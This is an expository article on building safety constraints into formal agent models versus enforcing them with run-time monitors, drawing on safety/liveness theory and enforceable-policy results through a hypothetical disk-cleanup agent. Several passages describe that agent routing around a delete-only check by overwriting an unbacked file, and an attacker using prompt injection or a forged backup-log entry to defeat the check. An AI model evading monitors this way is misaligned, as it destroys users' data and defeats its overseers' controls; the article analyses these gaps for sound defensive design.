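# Safety constraints in formal models of agents: built in from the start or added as checks

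## Agents, specifications and the places a safety constraint can go

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, an air-traffic scheduler, or a program that manages a server. An agent model is a mathematical description of the states the agent can encounter, the actions it can take, the effects of those actions, and the goal or reward it pursues. A safety constraint is a limit on the agent's behaviour that applies even when it interferes with the agent's task. For example, an automated taxi whose task is to reach the airport must not hit pedestrians, even if avoiding them makes it late.

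Standard agent models, in their basic form, include the task but not the safety constraint. Some designers make the constraint a basic component of the model, equal in status to the goal, as Weld and Etzioni (1994) did for planning programs in *The First Law of Robotics*. Others leave the model as it is and add checks when they build the agent, much as an operating system blocks a user from opening certain files. Besanson (2026) combines the two approaches in *SARC*, which lists constraints alongside states, actions and reward for agents based on language models, and then enforces them with checks while the agent runs.

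### What an agent model contains

The best-known agent model is the Markov decision process, the basis of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards). Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as a loop. At each time step t, the agent receives the current state Sₜ and picks one of the actions available in that state, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a numerical reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise the total reward it can expect over the long run, and its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, π(a | s). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

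Each run of the agent produces a sequence of states and actions, called a trace. A safety constraint, such as "never delete a file that has no backup", divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones, whatever kind of agent produced them.

Other kinds of model share most of these parts. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to one where a goal holds. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave each action a precondition, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps separate records of its beliefs about the world, its objectives and the plan it has committed to. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, included the plan so that the agent need not rethink every choice at every step. A language-model agent calls tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reads their output as text.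 *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) models it as a policy π(· | x, τₜ) that takes the user's task x and the history τₜ of all actions and observations so far, and returns the next action. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists five components for the same kind of agent (states, observations, memory, tools and policy), and neither a reward nor a constraint is among them.

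### Specification and implementation

An agent model is only a description. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish the agent function, an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action, from the agent program, the code that computes it on a physical machine. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its agent function is a table in which the vacuum cleaner sucks if the current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Many different programs could implement this function. Nilsson and Fikes likewise distinguished an operator, which describes an action for planning, from the routine that makes the robot move.

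A specification states precisely what the system must and must not do, regardless of how anybody builds it. In *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, Mackworth and Zhang use one language to model the agent together with its environment and another to specify the required behaviour. The designer then tries to prove that every trace the model can produce meets the specification. Mackworth and Zhang point out that much of this reasoning may happen in the designer's mind and not in the agent. So a robot can reliably obey a safety rule without containing any representation of it.

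In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) programmed a belief-desire-intention agent to drive a taxi around a grid. They wrote the properties it should have in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what holds always or eventually. One property was that, when a crash is unavoidable, the agent takes a direction that leads to low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction that leads to moderate damage. They verified the agent's plans with a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution. The proof covers decisions in a simulated grid where obstacles never move, and the team did not set out to evaluate a real car.

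A system can also meet its specification without doing what people wanted from it. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* distinguishes a requirement, which is a condition somebody wants to hold in the world, from a specification, which describes machine behaviour sufficient to bring that condition about. A specification mentions only things the machine shares with the world. For the requirement "no irreplaceable data disappears", a specification might be "never delete a file that has no entry in the backup log". Meeting it secures the requirement only if the log is accurate and the backups are still readable.

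### A disk that is too full

Suppose a disk is 95% full and an agent has the task of bringing it below 90%. Files A and C take up 3% of the disk each and have backups. File B takes up 6% and has none. (The example adapts one from Weld and Etzioni, whose software agent gets a disk below the same threshold by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.)

The Markov decision process for this problem has eight states, one for each combination of files still on the disk. The agent can delete a file or stop. Each deletion gives the agent a reward of −1. The agent also receives a reward of 10 when disk usage falls below 90%, which ends the run.

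| Plan | Disk afterwards | Total reward | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete B | 89% | 10 − 1 = 9 | Yes |
| Delete A, then C | 89% | 10 − 2 = 8 | No |
| Stop at once | 95% | 0 | No |

The agent deletes B, and this is not a malfunction. Russell and Norvig warn that with a rational agent, "what you ask for is what you get". Five of the eight states put the disk below 90%, B is missing from four of those five, and the reward does not distinguish between a file with a backup and a file without one.

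A variant of the problem helps distinguish between solutions. Suppose another program has locked file A, so the agent cannot delete it. Deleting C alone leaves the disk at 92%, so the agent can finish the task only by deleting B.

### The same rule in five places

The rule to add is "never delete a file that has no backup". It is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens.

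The smallest change is to subtract a penalty M from the reward whenever the agent deletes a file that has no backup. Deleting B then earns 9 − M, so any M above 1 makes the agent delete A and C instead. But if A is locked, the alternative to deleting B is stopping, which earns 0, so the agent deletes B unless M is at least 9. A designer who tests the agent with M = 5 will see good behaviour until somebody locks A. Raising M to 20 fixes that case while the reward for finishing the task is 10, but if somebody later raises that reward to 100, deleting B earns 79 and the agent will again delete it when A is locked. The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a similar penalty. It receives −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and whether it takes that risk depends on how many cans it expects to find.

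The designer can instead keep the rule separate from the reward, by defining a cost that is 1 when an action deletes a file without a backup and 0 otherwise, and requiring the total cost of a run to be 0. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, a decision model with a reward to maximise and separate costs that must stay within set limits. The agent looks for the highest reward among the policies that respect the limit, so it deletes A and C. If A is locked, it stops, however large the reward for finishing, because no reward can offset a breach of the limit. If the model also contains an action that backs up B, the agent can back up the file and then delete it, an option Weld and Etzioni built into their planner.

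The rule can also go into the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent ranks whole traces instead of adding up rewards. It ranks every trace in which all irreplaceable data survives above every trace in which some is lost, and uses success at the task only to break ties. This agent also deletes A and C, and stops when A is locked. It differs from an agent with a cost limit when something else threatens the data. If a second program is about to erase B, the preference gives the agent a reason to copy B elsewhere or halt the other program, even though nobody asked it to. The cost limit gives it no such reason, since it counts only the agent's own deletions. A strict ranking also causes problems under uncertainty. If every deletion has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the wrong file, an agent that puts data first never clears a disk, because stopping is safer. A cost limit of exactly zero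 has the same effect, but the designer can raise the limit slightly.

A fourth option is to restrict the available actions. In a Markov decision process, these may differ from state to state, and a planner may use an action only where its precondition holds, so the designer can supply a delete action that exists only for files with backups. The agent never considers deleting B, because the model contains no such action. It deletes A and C, or stops if A is locked. But the restriction covers only the delete action. If the agent also has a general command for writing to files, it can overwrite B with an empty file and free the same 6%.

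Unlike these changes, an external check does not change the agent model. The agent still has its original reward, calculates that deleting B earns 9, and issues the command. A small program between the agent and the file system looks up B in the backup log, finds no entry and blocks the deletion. This is a run-time check, a test outside the agent's decision-making that allows, blocks or changes an action when the agent attempts it.

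The agent's next action depends on its policy. The blocked command left the disk unchanged, so a fixed policy that chooses one action for each state of the disk will keep issuing the same command. A policy that uses the whole history, like the one in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, can respond to the refusal. It may delete A and C, having wasted one step. It may also overwrite B with an empty file, if the check covers only the delete command. The original reward favours overwriting B whenever A is locked, since any plan that gets the disk below 90% in fewer than ten steps beats stopping.

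Including the check in the agent's own model solves part of the problem. If the transition function specifies that trying to delete B leaves the disk at 95%, the agent can calculate in advance that the attempt carries a penalty of 1 and gains nothing, so it deletes A and C straight away. It still has no reason to leave B alone if it finds a command that the check does not cover.

### Two questions about a constraint

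The disk example shows two distinctions that the phrase "built-in safety" blurs. The first is whether a constraint is primitive or derived, which depends on the specification. A primitive constraint is a separate basic component, like the cost limit, while a derived one follows from something else, like the penalty in the reward. The second is whether a constraint works inside or outside the agent, which depends on the implementation. It works inside if the agent's own decision-making applies it while choosing an action, and outside if another part of the system applies it when the agent tries to act.

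Primitive and derived constraints can each be enforced internally or externally. An agent that plans under a cost limit has a primitive constraint and applies it internally. Besanson also makes the constraint primitive, but enforces it through gates and monitors around the language model, and rejects designs in which a hard constraint exists only as an instruction in the prompt. The penalty is derived and internal. A monitor that estimates the owner's loss from each proposed action, and blocks the action when the loss outweighs the benefit, is external, but its protection of B is derived from a valuation and disappears if the valuation changes. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, as the restricted delete action shows. The model represents the restriction as a shorter list of actions, but in the running system somebody has to write a delete tool that works only on files with backups,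 most naturally by putting a check inside it.

The most general argument that constraints need not be primitive comes from Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. If that is right, a separate constraint adds nothing that a well-chosen reward could not express. Besanson claims that a finite penalty cannot in general guarantee a hard constraint while leaving the original objective intact, but he does not claim that no reward can ever represent a constraint. The disk example is consistent with both positions, because a large enough penalty protects B for any given task reward, but no single penalty protects it for all of them. The dispute is therefore partly about maintenance, since a derived constraint has to be recalculated whenever somebody changes the task.

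Agent models also differ in what they count as inside or outside the agent. Sutton and Barto assign anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, including a robot's own motors and the computation of its reward. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats the agent as a language model plus its scaffold, the surrounding code that manages prompts, memory and tool calls, and assigns the tools to the environment. A backup check is then inside the agent if it is in the scaffold, but outside if it is in the delete tool. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines an agentic system as the language model, the tool runner and the runtime together, so the check is within the system in either place. The language model can also compute the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arrangement in which one model,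 under three different prompts, serves as policy, transition function and reward function. A penalty for deleting B would then depend on how the model interprets a prompt.

Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of what it can change, and this is the boundary that matters for safety. A backup check in a script that the agent has permission to edit is within the agent's control, wherever the check appears in the architecture diagram, but a check on a separate server that holds the only credentials for deleting files is outside its control.

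## Safety properties, security properties and enforcement mechanisms

The disk agent has a rule, "never delete a file that has no backup", and a task, getting the disk below 90%. It breaks the rule the moment it deletes file B. It fails at the task only if it never finishes, so no single moment in a run shows the failure. Computer scientists call requirements like the rule safety properties and requirements like the task liveness properties. Some security requirements are neither, because nobody can tell from a single run whether a system meets them.

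### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms "safety property" and "liveness property" for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property requires that something does not happen, and a liveness property requires that something does. In one of his examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that he was generalising two older requirements for ordinary programs, that a program never stops with a wrong answer and that it eventually stops. He needed broader properties because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop.

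Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the formal definition of liveness, along with one of safety, in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a trace as an infinite sequence of states, and if the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A state can include a record of the latest action. A property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Here σ is a trace, σᵢ is its first i states, α is any finite sequence of states, and β is any infinite continuation.

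- P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

So every violation of a safety property occurs at some finite step, and no later step can undo it. If the agent deletes B at step 3, the trace has already violated the property, whatever happens later. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of steps. For example, a disk that is still 95% full after a thousand steps may fall below 90% at the next one.

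β ranges over every sequence of states, including those that this agent on this disk cannot produce, so whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property depends only on the requirement. The model determines whether an agent can meet it. If another program has locked file A and the agent obeys the rule, anyone can work out at the start that the disk will stay too full, but this does not change how the requirement is classified.

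Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in P̄ but not in P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose that some finite beginning α had no continuation in L. Every trace that starts with α would then be in P̄ but not in P. Removing those traces from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

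In the disk example, let P be the whole assignment, which is that the agent never deletes a file without a backup and that usage eventually falls below 90%. P̄ is then the backup rule alone, because any finite trace that respects the rule has some continuation in which usage falls below 90%. L is the requirement that either usage eventually falls below 90% or the agent at some point deletes a file without a backup. L is slightly weaker than the task of reducing usage, but L and the rule together are equivalent to P.

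Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties (provided there are at least two possible states), so the theorem alone does not show that safety and liveness are the natural way to divide requirements. The division is useful because the two kinds of property need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "every file the agent has deleted has a backup". A liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease for ever, such as the number of files the agent still has to delete. It also has to assume that the agent gets a chance to act. If a busy server never runs the agent, the backup rule still holds but the disk stays full. Lamport's method allows such runs in proofs of safety and has to exclude them in proofs of liveness.

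The word "safety" is misleading here because a safety property need not concern harm. "Usage falls below 90% within ten steps" is a safety property, since a violation is visible at step ten. Conversely, preventing harm can require a liveness property. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a checker for plans that a language model writes, and tests it on an agent that works as a first-line security analyst. The test used one safe plan and several handmade unsafe variants. In one variant, the agent cuts a computer off from the network without first asking a human, which violates a safety property about the order of actions. In another, which models an attack that suppresses the response, the agent never cuts the computer off, which violates a liveness property. The checker can detect this omission before the run because it has the complete plan.

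Much of the recent literature on language-model agents uses "safety property" more loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of a plan as any temporal-logic formula over the finite trace that the plan produces. Under that definition, "the agent eventually resolves the ticket" is a safety property, though Lamport would call it a liveness property. The survey's main measure of success, the safe success rate, is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property, so an agent that refuses every task scores zero.

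### Three kinds of security policy

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, defined a security policy as a predicate on sets of executions. The predicate takes the set of all traces a system can produce and returns true or false for the system as a whole. He made the definition broad so that it would not depend on what any particular mechanism can enforce, then applied it to three familiar kinds of policy.

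Access control restricts which operations a user or program may perform on which objects. It is a safety property because a trace violates it as soon as a user or program attempts a forbidden operation. The backup rule has the same form, with deletion as the operation and the file as the object.

Availability means that nobody can deny others the use of a resource. If it requires only that no user waits forever, it is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. Schneider cites a 1984 definition by Gligor that sets a maximum waiting time and rules out any longer denial. Under this definition, availability is a safety property, because a violation can be detected once the limit passes. However, somebody has to choose the limit, and a request that succeeds one second late counts as a violation.

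Information flow concerns what people can infer about one thing by observing another, and it is not a property of single traces. Schneider shows this by comparing two systems. The first can produce every possible sequence of states, so seeing the variable x gives no information about the variable y. The second produces only the sequences in which x and y are equal, so anyone who sees x knows y. Every trace of the second system is also a trace of the first, so no test that looks at one trace at a time can accept the first system and reject the second. A monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties, which are properties of single traces, so no monitor can enforce exactly the policy that x reveals nothing about y.

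### Requirements that compare traces

The disk agent can leak information too. Suppose the disk also holds a medical test result. An outsider cannot read that file, but can read the log of deletions. The agent deletes A and then C if the result is positive, and C and then A if it is negative.

In both cases the disk ends at 89% and nobody loses any data. But an outsider who knows how the agent works can infer the test result from the order of the deletions. If the agent always deleted A first, the run with the positive result would be exactly the same but would reveal nothing. So whether that run is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the other case.

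*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a general form for requirements of this kind. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system T, represented by the set of its traces, has the property if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable systems, each represented in the same way, and T has it if T ∈ H. Every trace property P can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

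One hyperproperty that they formalise, observational determinism, applies directly to the disk. For any two traces t and t′ of the system, it requires that

t[0] =_L t′[0] ⟹ t ≈_L t′

where =_L means that a user with low clearance cannot tell two states apart, and ≈_L means the same for whole traces. The disk agent's two traces start in states that look identical to the outsider, because they differ only in the medical file. They diverge at the first deletion, so the agent fails the test.

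Hyperproperties also include requirements on averages over all runs. "The mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because a slow run is acceptable if slow runs are rare. It would be a trace property if the limit applied to the mean within each run. A limit on expected cost in a constrained Markov decision process is also a requirement on an average over runs. If the limit is 0.001 lost files per run, an agent that loses one file in every thousand runs meets it, but nobody can tell whether the agent meets it by looking only at the run in which the file was lost.

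The difference affects which tools an engineer can use to state and check a requirement. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) notes that the standard temporal logics, including linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL), refer to one path at a time, and adds operators that refer to several at once. The difference also affects what a confidentiality guarantee covers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents that call language models. It proves that every agent written in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider observes. It contrasts this with FIDES, an information-flow system whose confidentiality guarantee ignores decisions that depend on secret data. That gap matters for the disk agent, which never copies any part of the medical file into the log, so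 a tracker that follows only copied data finds nothing wrong.

### The property, the mechanism and the constraint

People often use "safety constraint" for three things. One is the property they want, such as "the agent never deletes a file that has no backup". Another is the enforcement mechanism, the part of the system that makes the property hold. The third is a constraint in the agent model, such as a cost limit on deletions, that affects how the agent chooses its actions.

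Several mechanisms can enforce the same property. The table shows four for the backup rule, assuming the agent can remove files only through the delete command.

| Mechanism | How it protects file B | What else it prevents or delays |
|---|---|---|
| The delete tool looks up each file in the backup log | Finds no entry for B and refuses | Deleting a file whose backup is missing from the log |
| The operating system gives the agent read-only access | Refuses every deletion | Deleting A and C, so the agent cannot finish the task |
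| A monitor blocks deletions until a full backup has finished | B has a backup before the agent can delete it | Deleting A and C straight away |
| A checker examines the whole plan before the run | Rejects any plan that deletes B without a backup | Plans that choose a file during the run, if the checker cannot tell which |

All four enforce more than the rule requires, though to very different degrees. Schneider showed that removing traces from a system never violates a safety property, so a mechanism that enforces a stricter security policy also enforces the original one. But in the extreme case, the mechanism allows no traces and the system is useless. A monitor that enforces an information-flow policy unavoidably blocks some behavior the policy allows. For example, it can forbid a program to send any message after reading a file. This keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but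 also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

Sometimes the mechanism enforces a different property from the intended one. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) discuss a rule that an airline's customer-service agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Ordinary program code cannot reliably decide what counts as asking, so they suggest that a developer could instead block the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this rule weaker but more precise. In one respect it is stricter than the original, because the tools stay blocked when a customer writes "I want compensation for the delay".

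A requirement has to be precise enough to separate allowed traces from forbidden ones before anyone can choose a mechanism to enforce it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% stated no requirements at all. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining "unsafe". They judged 93 requirements in three benchmarks to be enforceable by program code, and only five of these needed temporal logic or information-flow control. Most of the others needed only a check on a single tool call, such as verifying that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. All five came from a medical-records benchmark for which the researchers had generated the requirements with language models, so the low figure may reflect what benchmark designers write down more than what a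 hospital or an airline needs.

The property, the mechanism and the constraint can also occur without one another. An agent that cannot change files never deletes B, even though its model contains no constraint and no check runs. An agent that overwrites B destroys the data while still respecting a cost limit on deletions. Proving that an agent respects the constraint in its model therefore does not by itself prove the property that people wanted.

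### Accidents and adversaries

In everyday engineering, "safety" and "security" differ from the formal terms. Hong and colleagues explain that safety requirements limit the harm a system causes through accidents and faults, while security requirements limit what happens when an adversary is present. Their example is the rule that refunds above $50 require approval. Either an honest mistake or an attack can break this rule, so whether it is a safety or a security requirement depends on which risk someone has in mind, not on the rule's wording.

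The backup rule forbids the same traces whether the agent deletes B because it misread a file name or because an attacker planted an instruction in a document that the agent read (an attack called prompt injection).

The source of harm matters more for the mechanism than for the property. If the only danger is that the agent confuses two file names, a check on the delete command may be enough. An attacker who knows about the check will tell the agent to overwrite B instead of deleting it, or will forge an entry in the backup log. So a mechanism that works against accidents can fail against an adversary, even though the property is the same.

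Agents that maximise a reward do not fit neatly into this division. When A is locked, the disk agent's original reward favours overwriting B, so the agent will find the gap in the check just as an attacker would, although nobody intends any harm. A designer guarding only against accidents therefore still has to look for gaps as if there were an adversary.

### Thirty properties of an agent system

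Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, applied these ideas to systems in which several language-model agents work together. In their running example, a user asks a financial planner to create a budget and invest $1,000, and separate agents gather market data, calculate the risk and make the investment. Such systems typically use one protocol to connect agents to tools and another to connect agents to each other. Allegrini and colleagues argue that analysing each protocol separately misses failures that arise when a system uses both, such as two agents endlessly passing a task back and forth.

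Two models describe the system. The first covers the host agent, which deals with the user. The host agent's core works out what the user wants, a registry lists the available agents and tools, and a language model divides the request into sub-tasks and arranges them in a graph of their dependencies. An orchestrator schedules the sub-tasks, a communication layer sends them out, and the host agent combines the results into a reply. Formally, this model has eight components, none of which is a reward or a safety constraint. The second, the task life cycle model, covers a single sub-task, which moves between states such as CREATED, READY, DISPATCHING, IN PROGRESS, FAILED and COMPLETED.

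The requirements are in a separate list of 30 temporal-logic properties, 16 for the host agent and 14 for the life cycle. Allegrini and colleagues label 12 of them liveness and 10 safety, and put the rest under headings such as fairness and reachability. Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, the list contains 15 liveness properties, 13 safety properties and 2 that are neither.

One of the safety properties concerns trust in outside agents and tools:

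AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE))

AG means "in every state on every path". CL.invoke is the communication layer's call to an external entity EE, with a given protocol and data. VM(EE) means that the entity has passed a validation module's checks. So the system must never call an agent or tool that has not passed validation. If it does, the violation is visible at that call and nothing later can undo it.

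The protection this property offers depends on the validation module, which Allegrini and colleagues assume exists and works correctly. If the module approves a malicious tool, the system can call that tool without violating the formula. The formula also does not rule out one attack they describe, in which an agent without access to a sensitive tool passes an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has it. If both agents and the tool have passed validation, the formula permits every call in the attack.

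A liveness property from the life cycle model requires every sub-task to end:

AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))

AF means "eventually, on every path". A sub-task that fails and is retried can go from FAILED to RETRY SCHEDULED, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS, then fail again. The model allows every step, and every finite part of the trace could still lead to an end state. But if the system always permits another attempt, the cycle can repeat forever, which makes the property false. Limiting the number of attempts removes the cycle. The system must also avoid waiting forever on an agent that never answers, so Allegrini and colleagues separately require that every call to an outside agent eventually receives a response. The property still does not guarantee success, because a system satisfies it even if every sub-task ends in ERROR.

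The two properties that are neither safety nor liveness concern what is possible. Allegrini and colleagues describe one as requiring that the host agent can always reach a state in which it replies to the user, and write it as EF(Resp_H). In CTL, that formula means only that at least one path from the starting state leads to a reply, so it holds even if the system can also enter a state from which no reply is possible. The requirement as stated in English needs the stronger formula AG EF(Resp_H).

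Allegrini and colleagues wrote these properties to apply in any domain, and they leave deriving models from real code and checking them for violations to future work. Because the list is general, it does not protect file B. A validated file tool could delete B as part of a properly scheduled sub-task, and the system would still satisfy all 30 properties. Protecting B requires another property, AG(delete(f) → backed_up(f)), and a mechanism that enforces it.

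## What run-time checks can enforce and what proof can settle

To make sure the disk agent never deletes file B, we can check each action when the agent attempts it, or prove in advance that no run will include the deletion. A run-time check needs no information about the agent's later actions, but this also means it cannot enforce some requirements. A proof covers every run, but no general method can produce one for every program. Some researchers infer from this that safety has to be part of an agent's architecture and cannot reliably be added afterwards.

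### Why monitors enforce only safety properties

Schneider derived the limits of run-time checks from a description of how they work. His monitor runs alongside a program, observes each step just before it happens, and stops the program if the step would break the security policy. Firewalls and most of an operating system's protections work this way. The monitor has no information about what the program would do next or would have done with other inputs. Compilers and theorem provers are not monitors in this sense, because they get such information by analysing the program's text.

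Let P̂(σ) be the test that a monitor applies to a trace σ, which may be finite or infinite. Schneider's description implies three conditions on P̂:

- The monitor observes one run at a time. So a system satisfies the security policy exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every trace σ that the system can produce.
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad trace continue in the hope that later steps will repair it. If P̂(τ) is false for a finite trace τ, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
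- The monitor has to reject a bad trace after finitely many steps. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂ is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

If P̂(σ) is false, some finite beginning of σ must already fail the test, and so must every continuation of that beginning. This is the definition of a safety property, so a monitor that uses only the steps so far and has no power except to stop the run can enforce only safety properties. Some monitors, like the backup check on the delete command, block a step and let the program try another. Schneider found that counting these as monitors does not enlarge the set of enforceable security policies.

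The backup rule meets all three conditions, but the disk agent's task, a liveness property, does not. Every run starts with a disk that is too full, so a monitor that enforced the task would have to stop the agent before it deleted anything.

### A monitor with two states

Schneider's simplest example forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. He specifies the rule with a security automaton, a set of states, each with transitions for the steps it allows. If the current state has no transition for the program's next step, a monitor stops it.

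| Current state | Attempted step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Read a file | Allow, and change to "file read" |
| No file read | Anything else, including sending | Allow, and stay in this state |
| File read | Send a message | No transition, so stop the program |
| File read | Anything else | Allow, and stay in this state |

Suppose a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and tries to send a second message. The automaton allows the first message, changes state when the program reads the file, and stays in the new state during the calculation. That state has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops the program before the second message leaves. Two states are enough because the automaton only has to record whether the program has read a file. An automaton for the backup rule needs more states because it has to record which files have backups.

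The automaton enforces the intended rule only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some ways may be hard to find. The disk agent exploits this kind of gap in coverage when it overwrites B. Enforcement also requires that the program cannot change the automaton's state.

When several monitors check the same program, a step goes ahead only if all of them allow it, so together they enforce the conjunction of their security policies. This lets a designer write and check each rule separately, but the combination can be stricter than anybody intended. Suppose one monitor requires the disk agent to email the owner before each deletion, and another forbids sending after a file read. The agent can work under either rule alone, but under both, it can never start another deletion once it has read a file.

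### Steps that a monitor cannot stop

Monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how many seconds anyone can wait for a resource. This is a safety property, but halting the program cannot prevent a violation because time keeps passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program, although the person waiting still does not get the resource.

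*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating the steps a monitor can block from those it can only observe. In the paper's example, a monitor can block logins, requests and deliveries, but can only observe clock ticks and failures. One rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the trace is still acceptable, because the delivery may come next. If a fourth tick comes instead, the program has broken the rule and the monitor had no way to prevent it.

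Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a property if and only if three conditions hold. The empty trace must satisfy the property. An algorithm must be able to tell which finite traces still have an acceptable continuation. Every violating trace must have a beginning that no continuation can make acceptable and that ends in a step the monitor can prevent.

A designer can sometimes test a rule against these conditions automatically. If a finite-state automaton can describe the rule, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm exists but probably needs exponential time in the worst case. If the rule requires an automaton with an unlimited stack, no algorithm can give a correct answer for every such rule.

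For the disk agent, "the agent never deletes a file that has no backup" and "B always survives" are both safety properties, but a monitor on the agent's commands can enforce only the first. If a second program erases B, the monitor can at best record the loss.

### Monitors that hold back or add steps

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a step the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that the resulting trace always satisfies the property, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves an already acceptable trace unchanged.

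Suppose the disk agent must record each deletion in an audit log before it deletes anything else. The trace "delete A, log A" is acceptable but its prefix "delete A" is not, so this requirement is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to refuse the first deletion. An edit automaton can instead suppress the deletion, report success to the agent, and carry out both steps once the agent writes the log entry. If the agent tries to delete C before writing the entry, the disk never changes. Databases handle transactions similarly.

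An edit automaton can also repair an action. When the agent tries to delete B, the automaton can insert a command to back up B, then allow the deletion. The agent can then finish its task even when A is locked, which it could not do when the check blocked the deletion.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every infinite renewal property for which the empty trace is acceptable and an algorithm can decide whether any finite trace is acceptable. In an infinite renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. This class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. One such liveness property is that a program must eventually run an audit if it does anything at all. The automaton enforces this by holding back every step until the program runs the audit. If the program never does, none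 of its steps take effect, and the property holds because the empty trace satisfies it. Edit automata can therefore enforce some liveness properties without making the program do the required work.

When the automaton holds back a step, it must also simulate the step's effects convincingly. If the agent checks how full the disk is after the suppressed deletion of A, the automaton has to report the figure that would be correct if A were gone. A virtual machine can do this, but only within the system it controls. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out, because there can be no reply until the recipient gets the email. A monitor is also limited in which steps it can insert, since some require secret keys it does not have.

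### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares three methods of enforcing constraints on programs. A static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, a monitor observes it as it runs, and a rewriter changes it before it runs.

One of their examples is the rule that a program must never write to the boot sector, the first 512 cells of a disk in their model. No static analysis can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys this rule. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that simulates M on i without touching the boot sector, then writes to cell 0. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M eventually halts on i. An analysis that was always right about the boot sector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program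 ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A monitor can enforce the rule without deciding in advance whether a program will break it, because it stops any program that is about to write to one of the 512 cells.

This affects where to put a check in a system built on a language model. Suppose the disk agent writes a script and asks to run it. A check that reads the script and decides whether to allow it is a static analysis, and it must either reject some harmless scripts or allow some harmful ones. A check inside the file system can let the script start and block any attempt to delete B.

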